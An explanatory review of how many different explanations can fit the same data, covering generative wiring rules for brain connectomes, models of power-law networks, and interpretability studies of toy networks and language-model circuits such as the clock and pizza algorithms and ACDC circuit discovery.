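The team tried four other measures of similarity. Two assess mainly topology, and by these measures 99% of the artificial networks were as close to real brains as real brains were to one another. The other two also reflect where properties are located. They distinguished artificial networks from real ones, but neither identified an artificial network with realistic topography. The team did not rerun the search with the new measures and instead chose from networks grown while minimising max(KS). Since that search covered the whole range of parameters, a new search would probably not have found a much better network.

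Several of the ten rules cannot be told apart by topology, and all of them fail once the comparison includes topography. Diffusion MRI is poor at detecting long fibres, so the brain data used as the target might be unreliable. But the researchers note that rules fitted to tracer data from other primates also misplace the hubs and miss long connections, even though tracers follow actual fibres.

The rules don't need to reproduce particular connections if the aim is a compact description, as it was for Betzel and colleagues in 2016. But an account of how the brain was wired has to explain where the hubs go, because a real growth process puts them in particular places. *Design Principles for Reproducible Networks* (2026) notes that network models in general produce families of networks with similar statistics, whereas many biological systems repeatedly build the same network or one close enough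 to work.

### Hubs in the temporal lobe

Arnatkeviciute, Fulcher and colleagues had already reported the misplaced hubs in *Genetic influences on hub connectivity of the human connectome* (2021). They fitted the thirteen standard rules to a network of 180 regions. A rule favouring pairs with a high average degree fitted best, whereas the matching rule had done best elsewhere. Oldham and colleagues point out that the best-fitting rule can differ between studies because they trace fibres from the scans in different ways. The ranking of rules therefore depends partly on how researchers process the images, which is unrelated to how brains grow.

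The winning rule matched all four distributions reasonably well, with no KS statistic above 0.21. But the real hubs are spread across the brain, while those of the best artificial network were mostly in the temporal cortex. The correlation between real and artificial degrees was −0.05. The team then searched for parameters that maximized this correlation, ignoring the usual score, but it never exceeded 0.3 in 260,000 runs. The misplaced hubs were therefore mainly a limitation of the rules.

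Replacing distance with gene co-expression in the winning rule improved the fit and raised the correlation to 0.23. Arnatkeviciute and colleagues also had evidence for the role of genes that didn't depend on fitting a wiring rule. They compared identical and non-identical twins and found that genes explained more of the variation in strength for connections between two hubs than for other connections. The wiring rules, however, determine only whether a connection exists, and the researchers accept that the basic pattern might arise by chance before genes adjust the strengths.

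### Growth without shared neighbours

Another route to brain-like statistics uses neither shared neighbours nor neural activity. Morales-Gregorio, Kurth and Korvasová (2026), in *Geometric developmental principles for the emergence of brain-like weighted and directed neuronal networks*, studied maps of individual neurons in five species, including a worm, a fruit fly and a mouse. In these maps a connection has a direction and a weight, which is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. The model adds synapses one after another, and the chance that the next one joins a given pair is a mixture of three parts:

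- The first part falls exponentially with the distance between the neurons.
- The second grows with the number of synapses the pair already has, since branches that have met once are close enough to meet again.
- The third grows with the number of connections each neuron already has, as a stand-in for how far its branches extend.

The team supported the last two with measurements from mouse visual cortex. Synapses from the same neuron were closer together than synapses in general, and neurons with longer branches had more connections.

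Distance alone gave high clustering and short paths. Adding the second part gave a few very heavy connections, as in real networks, and only the full mixture also gave a few neurons with very many connections. Morales-Gregorio and colleagues call their three principles "both necessary and sufficient" to reproduce brain network architecture. The principles are sufficient for the four summary properties the team measured, which makes them a possible mechanism. The evidence doesn't show that they are necessary, because the team compared the full mixture only with simpler versions of it. Their paper also cites a 2024 model by Lynn, Holmes and Palmer in which correlated activity produces heavy connections and clustering without an effect of distance.

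The new model shows that clustering, which made the matching rule successful, can arise among neurons without any preference for shared neighbours. It doesn't directly compete with the matching rule as an explanation of human scans, however. When the team applied the model to connections between whole brain areas in mice, marmosets and macaques, its third part added nothing, and they concluded that different principles may operate at that scale.

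### Many settings of one rule

Even within a single rule, many combinations of parameters may fit. Most studies report the best ones, but Boelts, Harth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics*, estimated the whole set that is compatible with the data. They used a detailed digital reconstruction of the rat's barrel cortex, which processes signals from the whiskers. An existing rule predicted the chance of a synapse in each small volume of tissue from three counts. These were the release sites on the sending neuron (pre), the contact sites on the receiving neuron (post) and the contact sites on all neurons in that volume (all). The team gave each count an exponent:

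overlap = pre^a × post^b / all^c

In the original rule, a, b and c are all 1. The team simulated connectomes with many random combinations of exponents and trained a neural network to estimate which exponents had probably produced a given simulation's results. They then gave the network seven real measurements of how often neurons in the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, connect to different types of cortical cell.

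A broad range of exponents fit the measurements. The most probable values were close to 1, but b could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5. The exponents compensated for one another, so a larger a went with a smaller b. When the team fixed one exponent, the other two were almost perfectly correlated, at −0.97 or 0.99. The measurements therefore constrain combinations of the exponents much more tightly than individual exponents. The team thinks two exponents would probably be enough.

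A broad set of compatible combinations can still give definite predictions. The team repeated the analysis seven times, each time leaving out one measurement and predicting it from the other six. The predictions were close for five of the seven cell types, and the rule fitted the other two poorly even with all the data. These predictions hardly depended on which of the compatible combinations was right.

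The same method ruled out Peters' rule, a well-known hypothesis that neurons form a connection wherever their branches come close to each other. Boelts and colleagues tested a version in which two neurons connect if they share at least a certain number of small volumes of tissue. Under Peters' rule, one shared volume is enough, but the number estimated from the data was about 3 with the smallest volumes and about 28 with the largest. In a second version, each close approach produced a synapse with some probability. This probability would be 1 under Peters' rule, but the estimate from the data was about 0.3. Peters' rule also predicted more synapses than the sending neurons have release sites for, although its prediction was about right for one cell type.

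This doesn't refute the geometric model, which also relies on closeness. Branches may have to be close before a synapse can form, even if most close approaches don't produce one. But this does show that the data can rule out one hypothesis while leaving many others open.

### Power laws and protein networks

Network scientists had the same problem before brain modellers did. Around 2000 they found that many networks, including the World Wide Web, have degrees that roughly follow a power law. In a power law with exponent 2, for example, the fraction of nodes with at least x connections falls to a quarter each time x doubles, so a few nodes have far more connections than most. The most popular explanation was preferential attachment, in which new links tend to go to nodes that already have many.

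Mitzenmacher (2001), in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, traced this idea to a 1925 account of how species are distributed among plant genera. Benoit Mandelbrot later derived a power law for word frequencies from a different assumption, that a language conveys as much information as possible for the effort its words require. Small changes to a model can also change the distribution it produces. If incomes grow or shrink by random percentages, they approach a lognormal distribution, which can look much like a power law over a wide range. Adding a minimum income can produce a true power law. A power law is therefore very weak evidence for any one of these processes.

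The way researchers collect data can also produce the pattern. Mitzenmacher's 2005 editorial, *The Future of Power Law Research*, describes work on maps of the internet made by tracing the routes of data from a few starting points. This method finds more of the connections near the starting points, so it would yield an apparent power law even in a network where every node had the same number of connections. Mitzenmacher complained that the field kept producing models but hardly ever validated them. He wanted researchers to observe how networks change over time, check whether each step fits the model, and eventually use the models to control real systems.

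The shape of a finished network can reveal how it grew. In *Inferring Network Mechanisms*, Middendorf, Ziv and Wiggins (2005) generated 1,000 networks from each of seven growth models, with varied parameters, and counted how often each of 148 small patterns of connections occurred. They trained a classifier on these counts, and it identified the right model for 95.8% of networks not used in training. It also perfectly separated two sets of networks with almost identical degree distributions and clustering and similar path lengths. Most of its errors involved models that become equivalent at certain parameter settings, where no statistic could have told them apart.

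The team then applied the classifier to a network of 3,359 fruit fly proteins, in which an edge means that two proteins bind to each other. It chose a model in which the network grows by copying. A protein is duplicated along with its connections, and then the original or the copy loses some of them, but together the two proteins keep every function. This model scored 8.2, while the next best scored −6.8, and the classifier still chose it after the team randomly replaced about 45% of the edges. When the team included less reliable interactions, the winning score fell to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 2.9.

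The classifier could choose only among seven models, so the right one might not have been on the list. Its success still shows that some of the degeneracy comes from the choice of statistics. *Discriminative Topological Features Reveal Biological Network Mechanisms* concludes that a property found in almost every network is useless for choosing between models. Clustering and a few large hubs are nearly universal in brains, but counts of many small patterns may not be. However, the seven protein models differed more from one another than most brain wiring rules do, because several grow by adding nodes, while the brain models only add edges between fixed regions.

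### Data that could narrow the set

The most direct improvement is to compare individual connections. Salova and Kovács did this in *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure of neural connectomes* (2025), using maps of thousands of neurons from a fly, a mouse and a human. They built networks that were random except for a few properties copied from the data. Copying only the effect of distance made the largest hub in the mouse about ten times too small. Copying only each neuron's degree put connected mouse neurons 2.6 times too far apart on average. In all three species, a model that copied both the degrees and the total wiring length best predicted which pairs of neurons were connected. The model was not given data on physical contact, but 64% of the pairs it connected in the mouse were touching, compared with 6.4% expected by chance.

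That model takes each neuron's degree from the data, so it cannot explain why the hubs are where they are. A rule has to predict their locations. No rule fitted to human scans has passed this test, which has already excluded more rules than any other. The modest gains from gene expression suggest where to look next. For example, Oldham, Fornito and Ball propose that similar regions may connect over short distances and dissimilar ones over long distances, which none of the current rules allows.

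How much this detail matters depends on what one wants to explain. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) simulates signals passing through the complete wiring of a fly larva's brain. Almost any network with the same degrees and weights responded about as strongly overall as the real one, but the routes the signals took depended on the exact wiring.

Information about timing could separate rules that produce the same final network. Using fetal distances improved the matching rule's score by about 10%, but that model let every region form connections at every stage. In real brains, regions with less distinct layers finish producing neurons earlier and start connecting sooner. Hubs tend to lie in these regions, and may have become hubs partly because they started connecting early. Researchers could use a record of when each connection formed to test this, and to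 check the order in which each program adds its edges.

Experiments that interfere with development can exclude whole classes of rule. Several groups have blocked neurotransmitter release in mice and found that most synapses still form normally, and zebrafish develop basic visual responses without neural activity. Morales-Gregorio and colleagues cite this as evidence that activity plays little part in early wiring. If so, it counts against one biological reading of the matching rule, at least for the first connections. In that reading, regions with common inputs become connected because they are active together. Activity could still determine which connections survive. These experiments don't favour the geometric model over a rule based on similar gene expression, because neither requires activity. Separating those two would require changing the genes that a group of neurons expresses, without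 changing the neurons' positions or branches, and seeing which connections form.

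## Small trained networks in which every explanation can be counted

Brain modellers cannot test every possible wiring rule, but Méloux and colleagues studied artificial networks small enough that they could count every explanation that passes the usual tests.

### Every explanation of one tiny network

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. To explain the network, one has to say what algorithm it uses, in this case some combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, and which neurons carry out each step. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. The team tried both approaches.

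In the first approach, they tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then tried to read each of these as a set of logic gates. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, so reading it as a logic value requires choosing a cut-off, with higher values treated as 1 and lower values as 0. A reading was valid if the 0s and 1s of every neuron matched some gate applied to the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

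In the second approach, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each placement of steps on neurons with interchange interventions on every pair of inputs, making the same substitution in the network and the formula and comparing their outputs. The outputs matched for every pair in 159 placements, including some for each formula.

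### Two incompatible readings of the same neurons

The paper's appendix lists all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network of the same size. In the two readings below, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). These feed two neurons in the second layer, here named P and Q, which feed the output.

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | First reading: P | First reading: Q | Output (not P) | Second reading: P | Second reading: Q | Output (same as Q) |
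|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first reading, P detects that the inputs are equal, the output reverses P, and Q does nothing. In the second, Q detects that the inputs differ, the output copies Q, and P does nothing. Both readings fit the same activations because P and Q each have three levels of activity. P's activity is lowest when the inputs differ, higher when both are 0, and highest when both are 1. A cut-off of 0.151 gives the first reading of P, and 0.397 gives the second.

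An intervention could help distinguish the two readings. Suppose both inputs are 0, and we replace P's activation with the value it has when the inputs are 0 and 1. The output should change to 1 if the first reading is right and stay at 0 if the second is right. The first approach did not include this kind of test, which is partly why its counts are so large. Some of the readings are also near-duplicates, differing only in how a gate would treat a combination of values that never occurs.

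The second approach, which did include interventions, excluded far more explanations. This network had 114,230 valid readings but only 12 perfect placements, although the two searches allowed slightly different gates. The team tried 56 formulas for XOR, and only four could be placed anywhere in the network. All four are versions of "at least one input is 1, but not both", and none uses the other textbook method, which checks for A without B or B without A. The interventions therefore came close to identifying this network's algorithm, but they did not determine which neurons carried it out. The first network's 159 placements were an extreme case, since networks of this size trained on a single gate averaged about ten.

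### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The true number of readings is higher, because the team counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so training is not the only source of the problem.

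By contrast, the counts fell as networks learned more gates at once, up to four, and then levelled off. The team had expected a fall, because a network that learns more gates has to use its neurons more efficiently.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It took 784 pixels as input and had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with each of these, so if one exists, the whole network has at least 3,209. The problem is therefore not confined to logic gates, but this is weaker evidence that it occurs in larger networks, because the part the team searched was again tiny.

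### How much the lack of a unique explanation matters

Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity or sparsity did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. Training is not guaranteed to produce the smallest circuit that could perform the task.

Even a pragmatist who wants only prediction and control has a problem when explanations disagree about the effect of an intervention. Méloux and colleagues give an example of pragmatic reasoning from a dispute about interventions. Critics had argued that an intervention may work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still predicted the network's behaviour and allowed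 people to change it. This is a reasonable defence when those are the stated goals, but it cannot justify both readings of P and Q, which disagree about what happens if someone changes P. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) raises the same difficulty for explanations filed with a regulator. It compares circuits found under different but defensible choices of method, and reports that they are not functionally interchangeable.

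Another option is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network, and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that stricter tests can help when a network has two pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. A circuit containing either pathway alone reproduces the output, but adding interventions on single components to the test restores identifiability. This suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from weak tests. Méloux and colleagues still doubt that tests can always remove it, and point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions.

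Tiny networks may also be unrepresentative. The results on size and on multiple tasks suggest opposite conclusions about large language models, which have both far more neurons and far more to learn. Recent evidence suggests that the problem persists in some form. Makou and colleagues found it in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model has low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence is high.

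### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have also disagreed about the algorithms of networks that they had studied in great detail. One dispute concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They concluded that it represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and gives every possible answer c a score:

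score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, and w sets the angle between successive numbers. The score is highest when c is the correct sum. The network used five values of w, which arrange the numbers around the circle in five different orders. Wrong answers that score well with one value of w tend to score badly with another, so the correct answer has a clearly higher total score.

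The evidence for this algorithm was unusually thorough. The network's weights and activations had the regular, repeating pattern that the algorithm requires, and a weighted sum of the five scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the output. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing everything from the output except the five frequencies reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%.

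Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described another algorithm that also places numbers on a circle. The first algorithm, which they called the clock, has to multiply values from the two inputs. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each input gets. They trained one network with normal attention and one with attention fixed so that both inputs always counted equally. Both reached perfect accuracy, even though the second could not easily multiply.

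Instead of adding angles, the pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 10 + 6 all give 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of the third lies in the direction of 8 o'clock. All three are on the line between 2 and 8, so the line reveals the answer. The name comes from the regions around such lines, which look like slices of pizza. The method fails for 11 + 5, because these numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The score therefore has an extra factor, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart:

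score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 1 + 3 the extra factor is 0.87, for 0 + 4 it is 0.5, and for 11 + 5 it is 0. A network can make up for this weakness by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another.

The two algorithms give the same answers but differ in the scores they give them. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer clearly depended on the difference between the inputs, as in the pizza algorithm, but in the network with normal attention it did not. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the output, and the clock formula for 75%.

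They then varied the strength of attention gradually and found a sharp transition from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. This comparison covered only the networks that arranged the numbers in clean circles, about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained. The others used lines and more complicated curves, and neither algorithm describes them.

### One algorithm behind both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only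 10 is on both lists. In the proposed algorithm, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the correct answer is in the groups picked out on every circle.

The team proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number of hours on the clock face), and their experimental results were consistent with this. They also trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer, the best description of a neuron was nearly always a sum of two waves, one depending on the input a and the other on the input b. This is evidence against the clock algorithm as Nanda and colleagues described it, in which these neurons depend on products of the two inputs.

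The proposal reconciles the two accounts mainly by describing the networks more abstractly. McCracken and colleagues compare their proposed algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways, and they accept that networks may carry it out with quite different clock or pizza circuits. The proposal therefore allows for a real difference at the level Zhong and colleagues studied.

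A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), denies this difference. The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four types, using a clock face with 59 hours. They grouped the neurons that shared a circle and studied the shape formed by their combined activations. The shape was a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm requires, in networks with normal attention and in those with fixed attention. It was also a flat disc in two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of each algorithm. They conclude that the clock algorithm "does not occur naturally in practice".

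The reanalysis of the published networks is strong evidence against a pure clock. But the paper overstates how similar the two types are. It describes them as very close under all metrics, yet its own statistical comparison labels the difference "very strong" on one of the measures Zhong and colleagues used. Some neurons in the networks with normal attention also contain a term that depends on the sum of the inputs, as the clock algorithm requires. These networks probably use mostly the pizza's geometry, with a small contribution from multiplication.

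### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

In the other dispute, two teams reached different conclusions about the same type of network trained on the same task. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects and has to work out the result of applying one after the other. These permutations form a mathematical group, and this operation is its multiplication.

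Every permutation can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn the inputs into matrices, multiply them and choose the permutation that best matches the product. The researchers based this conclusion on the networks' weights and outputs, and confirmed it with ablations.

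Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found a different algorithm. Most neurons responded to cosets, which are sets of permutations with something in common, such as moving object 1 to position 5. A typical neuron is silent when the combined permutation belongs to a particular set, so its firing rules that set out. Together, neurons for all 25 combinations of object and position can narrow the possibilities to a single permutation. The team tested this account with interventions but wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

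Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons, present in every network examined. But neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues had explained when a neuron should be silent, but not how strongly it should respond otherwise.

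In the new account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. The network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so five vectors take 25 neurons and ten take 100. This explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned one kind of matrix much more often than another with the same dimensions. The more common kind needs only five vectors, whereas the other needs ten.

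Wu and colleagues also tested how strongly the earlier interventions supported the coset account. They repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the account could not describe, and the results again favored the account. The earlier interventions therefore gave it only weak support, although opposite results could have counted against it.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or one that guarantees higher accuracy.

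A program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. It calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the others in that network, and the most that differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this lead. If the lead is 10 points and could shrink by at most 4, the real network must also give the correct answer. If it could shrink by 12, the proof fails for that input. The proportion of inputs for which the proof succeeds is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. This minimum is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it will then be low.

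Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The coset account guaranteed a minimum accuracy of only 0% for all of them. The researchers' own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, and did so about three times as fast as checking every input. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. Inspection showed that many of these departed from the account in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Ordinary measures of fit had not exposed these gaps, because all the networks had both properties the earlier teams had described.

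A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because it limits the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. A low guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation, because it may result from choices made in turning the informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of the coset account may have been too pessimistic. A proof also doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since another explanation could in principle support an equally good proof.

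The method is also hard to extend to larger networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that small errors with no recognisable structure build up through the calculation and weaken the guarantee. The permutation networks have only 14,400 possible inputs, all of which a computer can check in about two seconds. A large language model has far too many inputs to check, so a proof would be much more valuable there, but nobody has yet explained one completely enough to support a proof.

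## Circuits that reproduce a language model's behaviour

Researchers studying large language models usually accept evidence weaker than a proof. They pick one narrow task and look for a circuit that performs it nearly as well as the whole model. The most popular task is indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a ring to", the model should continue with "Anna", the name that appears only once.

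### How researchers find a circuit

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so any component can influence any later one. Researchers draw each possible influence as an edge. GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 edges.

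A widely used program called ACDC removes edges one at a time. Makou and colleagues ran it on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and it should continue with the target. Each sequence also has a corrupted version, in which other random words replace the repeated five, so nothing points to the target any more. The program then works as follows:

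1. It runs the model on both versions and stores the activations.
2. Starting near the output and working backwards, it takes one edge and replaces the signal on it with the signal from the corrupted version.
3. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, the program leaves the edge disabled. Otherwise it restores the edge.
4. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

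The researchers then test the circuit on new sequences. The circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task when every other edge carries the corrupted signal. It is necessary if the model fails when only the circuit's edges are disabled. Other programs use gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, or train an on-off switch for every edge while penalising the number left on.

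The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect which ones it keeps. If either of two edges can do the same job alone, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other compensates, and then keeps the other. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the order in which ACDC tested the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, while 608 appeared in at least one.

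Chen and colleagues also trace how researchers come to treat a circuit that reproduces a behaviour as its mechanism. In an influential early paper, researchers looked for the part of the model "responsible for completing the task", and researchers still commonly speak of "the" circuit for a task. Some benchmarks reward the smallest circuit that performs well, and others compare the result with a single circuit planted in advance. These practices all assume that each task has only one circuit. The tests for sufficiency and necessity don't check this assumption, which had already proved false in the toy networks of Méloux and colleagues.

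### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues tested whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They extracted three circuits for each band and three for the control from each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75 circuits.

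The models seemed at first to process rare words differently. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words had more edges. Two circuits from the same band also shared a slightly larger fraction of their combined edges than two from different bands.

The edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition could not do the task at all on their own, and only 1–2% of them reappeared in all three extractions. The team then added each condition's own edges to the strict core, the set of edges that all five conditions shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81–97% as large as the gain on the condition the edges came from, so the edges were useful but not specialised.

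| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Circuit accuracy retained by the strict core | Benefit to other conditions, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 14% | 97% |

The strict core performed poorly in the largest model, probably because a large model has many interchangeable edges and ACDC rarely picks the same one in all five conditions. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70M.

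Many studies would have missed this difference because they evaluate a circuit with every outgoing connection of each of its components, including connections that the search removed. Scoring the strict core of the 1.4B model this way inflated its accuracy from about 12% to about 97%.

The team also ran interchange interventions that did not depend on the circuits. They replaced the model's internal state at the final word with its state from a sequence in another band. In the models with more than 70M parameters, the output switched to the other sequence's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band. However, in two of these four models the swap worked best at the last layer, where the model may already have found the answer. The result is therefore better evidence of how the model represents the answer than of how it finds it.

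A failure to find specialisation is convincing only if the tests could have detected it. As a positive control, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall an answer memorised in training. In six of them, ablating attention heads impaired only copying and ablating MLP blocks impaired only recall, confirming that the two rules relied on different components. The usual procedure found circuits for the two rules that overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for repeated extractions under one rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. The tests can therefore detect a clear division of labour in a tiny network, but they might miss a subtler one in a large model.

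The main result also held on a grammar task, in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are". But the tendency for rarer words to have larger circuits did not appear there, so it may be specific to copying.

### Nearly separate circuits with a few edges in common

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits by training a switch for every edge, as some earlier programs do, and adding a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit they had already found. They also used a harder test, in which all edges outside the circuit carried zero instead of a signal from a corrupted input.

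In GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both answered every question correctly but shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other sets of grammar and programming questions, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11% and were at least 91% accurate. Overlaps were similarly small in Pythia-160M, although its circuits for indirect object identification were only about 80% accurate.

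Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many mechanisms for one task, and that no small core is essential to all of them. But some of their results suggest a common core. After 20 searches, 7,382 edges had appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 in all of them, yet those 11 edges on their own were over 90% accurate. The team then reduced them to a path of three edges, which runs from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, and was 86.7% accurate by itself.

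Removing any one of the three edges from the full model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, so the model usually chose the wrong name. Ablating one edge at a time would therefore have made all three look dispensable. When the team barred its search from using any of the three, the resulting circuits were only 52% accurate on the full task, close to guessing. The team found good circuits without these edges only when it split the task by the order of the names and searched for a separate circuit for each order.

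The two original circuits are not independent either. Removing the smaller one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the other circuit were an independent route, it should have kept the model working. The 96 edges they share may be crucial, or the rest of the model may interfere with the damaged circuit. In either case, a circuit that works with the rest of the model switched off doesn't necessarily work as a backup in the full model.

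### Self-repair and the choice of ablation

Some redundancy appears only after a network is damaged. In GPT-2 small, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that do little until a researcher ablates the heads that normally copy the name. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later described similar compensation as the hydra effect. Such compensation can hide a component's importance, because ablating the component may change the model's output only slightly.

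Chen and colleagues argue that self-repair cannot explain their results, because backups become active only when the model is damaged, whereas their alternative circuits are active in normal operation. But they tested each circuit with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero, which is severe damage. To show that both circuits normally contribute, they would have to measure each one's effect while the rest of the model runs.

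The replacement value can make a circuit several times larger. With the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of 353 edges when Chen and colleagues replaced signals with those from another input, but 2,195 when they used zeros. A signal from a similar sentence still carries what the two sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zeros remove this too, so the circuit has to supply more of the computation. A circuit's faithfulness therefore also depends on what replaces the rest of the model. When Makou and colleagues rescored their circuits using zeros, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models.

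### Every subset of twelve neurons

Interpretability researchers often show that changing a group of neurons changes a model's answer. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary. He used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models so that he could test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

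Yavuz used questions that require two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then name Scar. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 selected neurons while the model answered the simpler question of who the main character is, then inserted them while it answered the full question. The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Inserting the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

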